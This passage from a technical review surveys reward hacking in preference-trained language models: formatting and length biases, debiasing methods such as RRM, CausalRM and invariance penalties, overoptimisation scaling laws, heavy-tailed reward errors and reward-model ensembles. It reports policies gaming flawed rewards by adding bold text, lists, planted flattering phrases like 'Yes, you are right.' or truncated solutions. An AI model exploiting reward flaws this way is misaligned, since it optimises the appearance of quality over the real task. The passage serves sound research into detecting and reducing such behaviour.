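| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The first of the three rounds produced about as much formatting as the single large round, even though it used a third of the prompts. The rest of the increase came from sampling new answers in the later rounds. Once a round of training has made the policy use more bold text, more of the answers sampled in the next round contain it, so there are more of them for the reward model to favour.

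The table alone doesn't establish reward hacking, because neither measure shows whether the true reward rose or fell. The win rate tripled after three rounds, but the judge was GPT-4, which favors bold text and lists. The mathematics scores changed little, with some rising and others falling. The added pairs also can't account for all of the formatting. Another team's policy, trained from the same starting point with the three-round method's public recipe and ordinary preference data, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%.

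### Why format is easier to change than content

Training shifts probability among answers that the policy can already produce, and many of these are usually formatted. Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers to a prompt contain bold text. Using bold every time would result in a KL divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.9 nats, from the original policy. If the same policy solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, solving it every time would result in a divergence of 4.6 nats. The KL penalty would therefore be about five times as large for learning to solve the problem as for learning to use bold, even if both raised the score equally.

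Sampling adds to the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt for DPO and trained on the best and worst. If all five answers to a hard question are wrong in similar ways but two contain lists, a biased reward model will rank them largely by format. A change of format also works on almost every prompt, so the whole training set reinforces it, while learning to solve one problem seldom helps with an unrelated one.

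### Filtering and penalties

The simplest fix is to delete every training pair in which an answer contains bold text or a list. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version of ODIN's two-headed reward model that removes the reward's correlation with the number of bold words or list items, rather than with length.

Bold text is much rarer than length differences. Fewer than 2% of answers contain it, and many training batches have none, which leaves the correlation undefined or unstable. With a strong penalty on bold, accuracy in one RewardBench category fell from 98.3% to 81.5%. Grouping the pairs that contain bold text, and skipping the penalty for batches without it, brought accuracy back to 97.5%.

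*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. A small classifier uses the reward model's internal representations of two answers to predict which one has the unwanted feature. As the reward model learns from human preferences, a penalty removes the information that makes this prediction possible.

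The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version, followed by its accuracy on four RewardBench categories. Zhang and colleagues had removed test pairs in which only one answer was formatted.

| Reward model | Bold | List | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
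| Two heads (Zhang and colleagues) | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Mutual information (Li and colleagues) | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

Filtering removed the bias but also 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points in every category. Both penalties removed the bias with much smaller drawbacks.

Li and colleagues describe the training data as UltraFeedback plus 0.7% of pairs biased toward bold and 1.4% biased toward lists. All 18 figures in their comparison columns are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published a year earlier, so the paper is not an independent replication, and only the last row appears to be new. The added pairs alone also can't explain the 89.0% and 92.5%. When Zhang and colleagues added the same mix to filtered data, the rates were 83% and 80%, so formatted answers already in UltraFeedback probably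 contributed. The higher accuracy in the last row may be partly due to the base model, since Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.

Each penalty covers only the features a developer has named, and adding one penalty can make another less effective. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted an agreeable opening phrase mostly in preferred answers. They then tested reward models on pairs where they had added the phrase to the worse answer. Accuracy was 82.6% for a standard reward model, 88.6% with a penalty on the phrase, and 84.4% with penalties on both the phrase and length.

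### Robust reward model training

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove such features without listing them. Its method, robust reward model training, starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The prompt and the two answers together determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one answer serves that prompt. The answers alone determine an artefact A, which covers length, format and stock phrases. S should influence the preference label, but A may also influence it.

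Ordinary comparisons cannot settle this if A and S always vary together, for example when every better answer is also longer. Both answers in an ordinary pair were also written for the same prompt, so the reward model can often pick the preferred answer without using the prompt.

Liu and colleagues therefore borrow answers from other prompts, as Singhal and colleagues had done. They shuffle the dataset twice, which matches each prompt with two others and gives it six available answers: its own two and four borrowed ones. These make 15 pairs, which they label by three rules:

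- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that answer wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

The second rule produces eight of the 15 pairs and is the main reason that artefacts cancel. An answer wins when it appears with its own prompt and loses when it appears with a prompt from another example, and its formatting is the same both times. Suppose 60% of the original winners contain bold text but only 40% of the original losers do. In the eight new pairs, both winners and losers contain it 50% of the time on average. Across these pairs and the original one, the shares are 51.1% for winners and 48.9% for losers.

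The original pairs stay in the data, so this dilutes the bias but doesn't quite eliminate it. Liu and colleagues also discard many of the new pairs because they are too easy. They run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. The final dataset has 2.4 million pairs, up from 700,000.

The method assumes that an answer written for a prompt is always better than one borrowed from another prompt, which is usually true. It also assumes that every spurious feature can be recognised without seeing the prompt. Bold text can be, but agreement with a user's mistaken opinion can't, because it depends on what the user said. Borrowed answers rarely agree with the user, so the new pairs could reinforce the bias towards agreement.

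### What robust training achieved

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15% with Gemma-2-9B as the base model. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, which rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-n and DPO, and compared the results with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Optimisation | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average characters |
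|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

The DPO result is often quoted as a gain of 19 points in length-controlled win rate, from 33.46% to 52.49%. Without the length correction, the gain is only about two points, so much of the improvement comes from reaching a similar win rate with answers 29% shorter. The best-of-n results are stronger evidence for the principle. Going from 8 to 64 samples raised the length-controlled win rate by less than four points with the ordinary reward model and by 15 points with RRM, so additional optimisation helped more when the reward was harder to fool, at least up to 64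 samples.

Liu and colleagues didn't report how much bold text or how many lists these policies used. They did test a planted artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in training. When they then added the phrase to some best-of-n candidates, the ordinary reward model chose answers with it more often than RRM did.

### Forcing invariance to a named feature

A reward is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would leave every score the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, wanted this property without having to write altered versions of each answer. They sort answers into groups by the feature, such as with and without a phrase, or by bands of length. Training then minimises

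preference loss + λ × (sum of differences between the groups' score distributions)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of difference, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only when two groups have the same distribution of scores. In a second version, called conditional, the penalty compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

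The developer must be able to name and measure the feature. The unconditional version also requires that quality not vary with the feature. Otherwise it removes reward for real quality, as some length corrections do. The conditional version allows for a difference in how often the two groups win.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal score distributions don't guarantee invariance either. Suppose quality q is spread symmetrically around zero, and a reward model scores plain answers q and bold ones −q. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, yet adding bold text to a good answer changes its score from positive to negative.

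### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues avoid naming features. Their reward model, CausalRM, compresses the language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Only the causal part feeds the score. Four other pressures shape the split:

- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original representation from the two parts together.
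- A second scoring layer tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part.
- The network that produces the two parts learns to make that prediction fail.

The last two are meant to keep useful information out of the non-causal part, which the score ignores, but they don't keep spurious information out of the causal part. If bold text predicts the labels, it helps the causal part fit the comparisons, and the second scoring layer penalises any trace of it in the non-causal part. The limit on information can discourage weak cues, but recording whether an answer contains bold text takes at most one bit. CausalRM therefore depends on the assumption that the features that help its score fit the comparisons are the ones that make an answer better.

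CausalRM resisted a planted phrase well. Yang and colleagues added the phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, then inserted it at random in the test answers. Compared with training on clean data, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM was also more accurate than ODIN and the invariance penalty, which had been given information about the phrase. Removing both limits on information cut CausalRM's accuracy from 70.6% to 46%, while removing the adversarial part cut it only to 67.3%. Yang and colleagues did not test bold text or lists.

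### What comparisons cannot reveal

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a method can provably separate genuine features from spurious ones, and identifies two ways to do so.

The first needs a measurable stand-in for the spurious feature, such as a label saying whether an answer contains the planted phrase. The hidden spurious features must change enough when the stand-in changes, and the text must contain enough information to recover all the hidden features. Training can then isolate everything that is independent of the stand-in, but it discards any part of quality that varies with the stand-in.

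The second route uses several labellers with different biases instead of a stand-in. Each labeller's reward must be a weighted sum of hidden features. If every genuine feature influences all the labellers and no spurious feature does, the genuine features are the ones they all share. This route can't distinguish a bias that every labeller has from a genuine reason for preferring an answer.

Human and AI labelers may share a bias toward formatting. Bold text and lists were more common in winning answers in both the human votes and GPT-4's choices, so adding AI labels to human ones wouldn't necessarily expose the bias. These patterns are averages over many voters, though, and some individuals may not care about formatting.

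Comparisons also can't show whether people prefer lists because lists make an answer clearer or because better writers happen to use them. Editing the list out and asking people to compare the two versions would separate these explanations, but it wouldn't settle whether a preference for lists should count as part of quality. Zhang and colleagues made that decision themselves when they set their target at 50%.

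Ng and colleagues tested only the first route, with small language models. On data with a planted agreeable phrase, their reward model was 63% accurate in the worst test condition, compared with 54% for the invariance penalty and 47% for a standard reward model. They did not train a policy.

### When resistance to a bias produced a better policy

None of these studies trained a policy on a reward repaired specifically for bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues used their repaired reward only to re-rank existing models, and Li and colleagues worked only on the reward model. For formatting, the results therefore support only the weak form of the principle, that repaired rewards have fewer exploitable answers. The evidence for the strong form comes from the broader methods and is mixed.

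Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then trained policies with PPO. With the standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 19.8%.

They also trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept.

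| Reviews | Standard reward | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon shoes | 67% | 65% | 82% |
| IMDB films | 74% | 88% | 58% |

On the film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the policy's bias the most but also led to the lowest accuracy of the three. This is an exception to the strong form, since the policy relied less on the spurious feature but did its task worse.

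In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a policy trained with PPO against CausalRM answered 74% of the main test problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained against a standard reward model. A policy trained against InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting the representation, answered only 48% correctly. InfoRM was nearly as accurate as the standard model on mathematics comparisons (66.1% against 67.9%), and on dialogue data it had lost only 4 points to the planted phrase, far less than the standard model.

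As training went on, that policy often cut its solutions short and left out the required box around the final answer, so the grader found no answer to mark. The box is also formatting, and a reward that doesn't depend on it doesn't train the policy to keep it.

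## Larger reward models under increasing optimisation

Most fixes for length and formatting biases target those particular features. A developer can also try to make a reward model harder to fool in general, by making it larger or training it on more comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured how much this helps as optimisation gets stronger. Its curves are the clearest quantitative statement of the principle that harder-to-fool rewards reduce reward hacking, though later work found several ways in which a better reward model can fail to produce a better policy.

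### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold reward model, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

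One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34, below the starting policy's average of zero.

### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a regular curve. With d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted formulas are

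best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation offsets that gain. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also called β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

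The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from its slope, α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Putting this back into the formula gives a height of

α/(2β) × (α − α/2) = α²/(4β)

Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. The table shows this for invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout.

| d | KL (nats) | Samples needed | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.125 |
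|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 2.00 |

The gain from the more robust reward model peaks at d = 4, where the gain from the other model has fallen to zero. Reaching that peak would take an impractical 24 million samples, but at 147 samples the more robust model's gain is already 50% larger than the other's.

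For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the peak from 1.4 to 5.0. But the second peak is about 400 nats from the starting policy, so this extrapolation would need its own test.

### What size and data changed

As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so larger reward models helped mainly by delaying the decline.

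More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though β followed a less regular trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both, although a larger policy might be expected to find more of the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold for models able to manipulate the reward deliberately.

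The KL penalty did not make the reward harder to exploit. For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score s is then

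s × Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. Optimisation is less efficient than it appears, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

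Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The more answers a developer samples, the more likely the winning score is an overestimate, which is one reason to combine several reward models. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then starts to fall, further sampling will not bring it back up, so the developer can search for a single best n.

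### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model's scores define quality in these experiments. If it scores bold text higher, a proxy that learns to do the same is correct by that definition. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work. Human labels add a second source of overoptimisation, the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. Labellers may, for instance, choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The coefficient β doesn't capture such errors, because it measures how well the proxy imitates its labeller under optimisation. A larger reward model may also imitate the labeller's mistakes more accurately.

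The labels were also free of noise, since the answer with the higher gold score always won.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the simple rule for data size that Gao and colleagues didn't find. In a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

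where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The remaining term, p, is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however much the developer knows about the true reward. This explains why Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve begins as a nearly straight line in d. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

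The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats of additional optimisation. The gains also slow sharply. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit by only 37%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score across training sets. It still explained about 95% to 96% when they added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

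These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, without training a policy. The label noise was random, so it doesn't represent a consistent preference for long or confident answers. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so it can't represent spurious features. It gives an upper limit on how much a policy can gain from a given amount of data, but doesn't predict how the policy will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

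### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

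With all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under the weaker constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but their best-of-n formula fitted about equally well.

The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This agrees with the results for larger reward models, but in DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model.

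Overoptimisation can occur because the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A and B start out equally likely. One labeller preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody judged C. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. A policy that gives A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that gives C 99.8% of the time and A and B 0.1% each. In real training, labellers judge almost none of the possible answers.

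Rafailov and colleagues also added a length correction to DPO. This changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but win rate still fell under strong optimisation, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Optimisation can make rare, overrated answers common, as the earlier comparison of two flawed reward models showed. A reward model's test error is an average, so mistakes on rare answers barely affect it.

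Suppose all answers deserve the same score, and a reward model scores them correctly except for one in a million, which it overrates by two points. Its average error is two millionths of a point, and a test on 10,000 random answers has a 99% chance of including none of the overrated ones. But with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the best policy for this reward gives an overrated answer 99.8% of the time.

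*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited data from the same source does not solve the problem when the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. Reward model training then finds the best approximation for the starting policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for the answers the policy produces later. A larger reward model can reduce this mismatch by representing the true reward more closely.

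*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy instead of by the reward model's prediction error. Lamparth and colleagues' proof that a fixed audit can miss bad training outcomes also supports this choice.

### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A stronger KL penalty would have prevented the failure in that example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that no penalty is strong enough when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

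Suppose this probability is 1/t³ for large t. Errors above 1,000 points affect one answer in a billion. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average proxy reward by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats, and its true reward may not improve. A policy that gives answers with errors above 100,000 points once in 10,000 answers achieves a similar gain with a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.55 points.

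Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but training might not find them. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward as high as desired.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

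If light tails are typical, heavy-tailed errors do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline happens because errors depend on the quality of the answer. A reward model's errors can average zero at every level of quality but vary most among mediocre answers, in which case the highest scores go mainly to mediocre answers that the model happens to overrate. Reducing the average error will not help much if these overestimates remain.

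### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank answers perfectly and still be a poor guide for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, where reward variance is the spread of scores across the policy's own answers. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its score is above the average for that prompt. If the likely answers all have nearly the same score, each update is tiny, even when the ranking is correct.

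Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales inversely with the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained proxies on different mixes of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. Another reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the differences between scores. The table shows some of the rewards, converted to a common scale.

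| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward that ranked outputs perfectly but had only small differences between their scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Early in training, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94, so accuracy did add information.

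This result concerns the speed of training more than its final outcome. With long enough training against a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it.

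Some reward errors can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a policy that can easily find a mediocre answer but rarely produces the best one. Under the true reward, the policy may first concentrate on the mediocre answer, after which the reward variance collapses and progress toward the best answer becomes very slow. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can avoid this delay, so correcting that error can slow training even though it makes the reward more accurate.

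### Benchmark scores and the policies that followed

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets. They used each one to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is the average over all 11 benchmarks in the evaluation suite.

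| Reward model | RewardBench score | Policy's GSM8K accuracy | Policy's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, but the differences between the four policies are small, and all of them improved on the starting average of 56.8. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a much higher RewardBench score can fail to produce a better policy than that it produces a worse one.

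A likely reason is that the training prompts all came from UltraFeedback, so the reward models trained only on that dataset were scoring answers to familiar kinds of prompts. The mixture may have improved performance on RewardBench questions that had little to do with this training. Ivison and colleagues also found that the smaller UltraFeedback reward model trained policies that were worse at mathematics when the prompts came from elsewhere. Larger reward models helped most in mathematics. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%.

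In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar mismatch with judges, which are language models that read two answers and choose the better one. They trained judges for creative writing on the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

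With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a peak Elo rating (a score based on pairwise wins and losses) of 961, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached 803. The reasoning-judge policy later fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge. Some earlier versions of the reasoning judge were less accurate than the final version but trained better policies.

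Larger verdict-only judges still produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less conclusive because Raychev and colleagues also trained them by different methods. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge and may have shared some of the smaller verdict-only judges' biases. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

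## Ensembles of reward models

A larger reward model usually requires a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to fine-tune several reward models from an existing language model and combine their scores. If the members of this ensemble make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others. The policy then has to find answers that several members overrate to get an undeservedly high combined score. Such answers are rarer when the members' errors are more independent.

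### Combining the scores

The simplest rule for combining the members' scores takes their mean. A second rule takes the median, so one extreme score has little effect. A third subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which lowers the score of any answer the members disagree about. The most conservative rule takes the lowest score.

In this invented example, five reward models score a good answer worth 1 point and two bad answers worth 0.

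| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Bad, one outlier | −0.2, 0, 0, 0.2, 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bad, shared error | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.86 | 2.8 |

When only one member's score is an outlier, every rule for combining the scores ranks the good answer above the bad one, although the mean would fail if the outlier were above 5. No rule helps when the members share an error. They then agree closely, so subtracting the standard deviation barely changes the score.

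Most real errors fall between these two cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the mean's error:

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Here J is the number of members, σ² is the variance of each member's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. With five members, the variance falls to 0.2σ² if the errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more members cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ².

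The scores also need a common zero point, which training on comparisons does not provide. Suppose two members give answer A 2 points and answer B 1 point, while a third gives A 0 and B 1. The most cautious rule compares the lowest scores, 0 for A and 1 for B, and picks B. If the third member adds five points to both of its scores, it still prefers B, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. The mean avoids this problem because the added points raise every answer's average equally. For the other rules, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps each pair centred near zero.

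### Favourable results with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In some experiments they flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members, which shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

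Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model in best-of-n with 12,500 samples, or by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble prevented overoptimisation, and so did subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Using the mean alone still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

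In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, training against the mean multiplied the variance between members by about 2.5, so the policy was moving towards answers the members disagreed about. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

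Coste and colleagues also optimised against each ensemble member separately. Optimising against the member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did, so validation loss did not predict which reward model was safest to optimise against.

### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues studied such differences using real preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

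Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in a conversation, used human comparisons. The third was writing news summaries consistent with the article. Its reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another, so they already had a fixed zero point.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on consistency. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and model size.

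The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the selected summaries an average of 2.35, while those with the same seed gave them 2.63. A second reward model from the same pretraining run therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as one from a different run. Given 16 summaries, two reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not.

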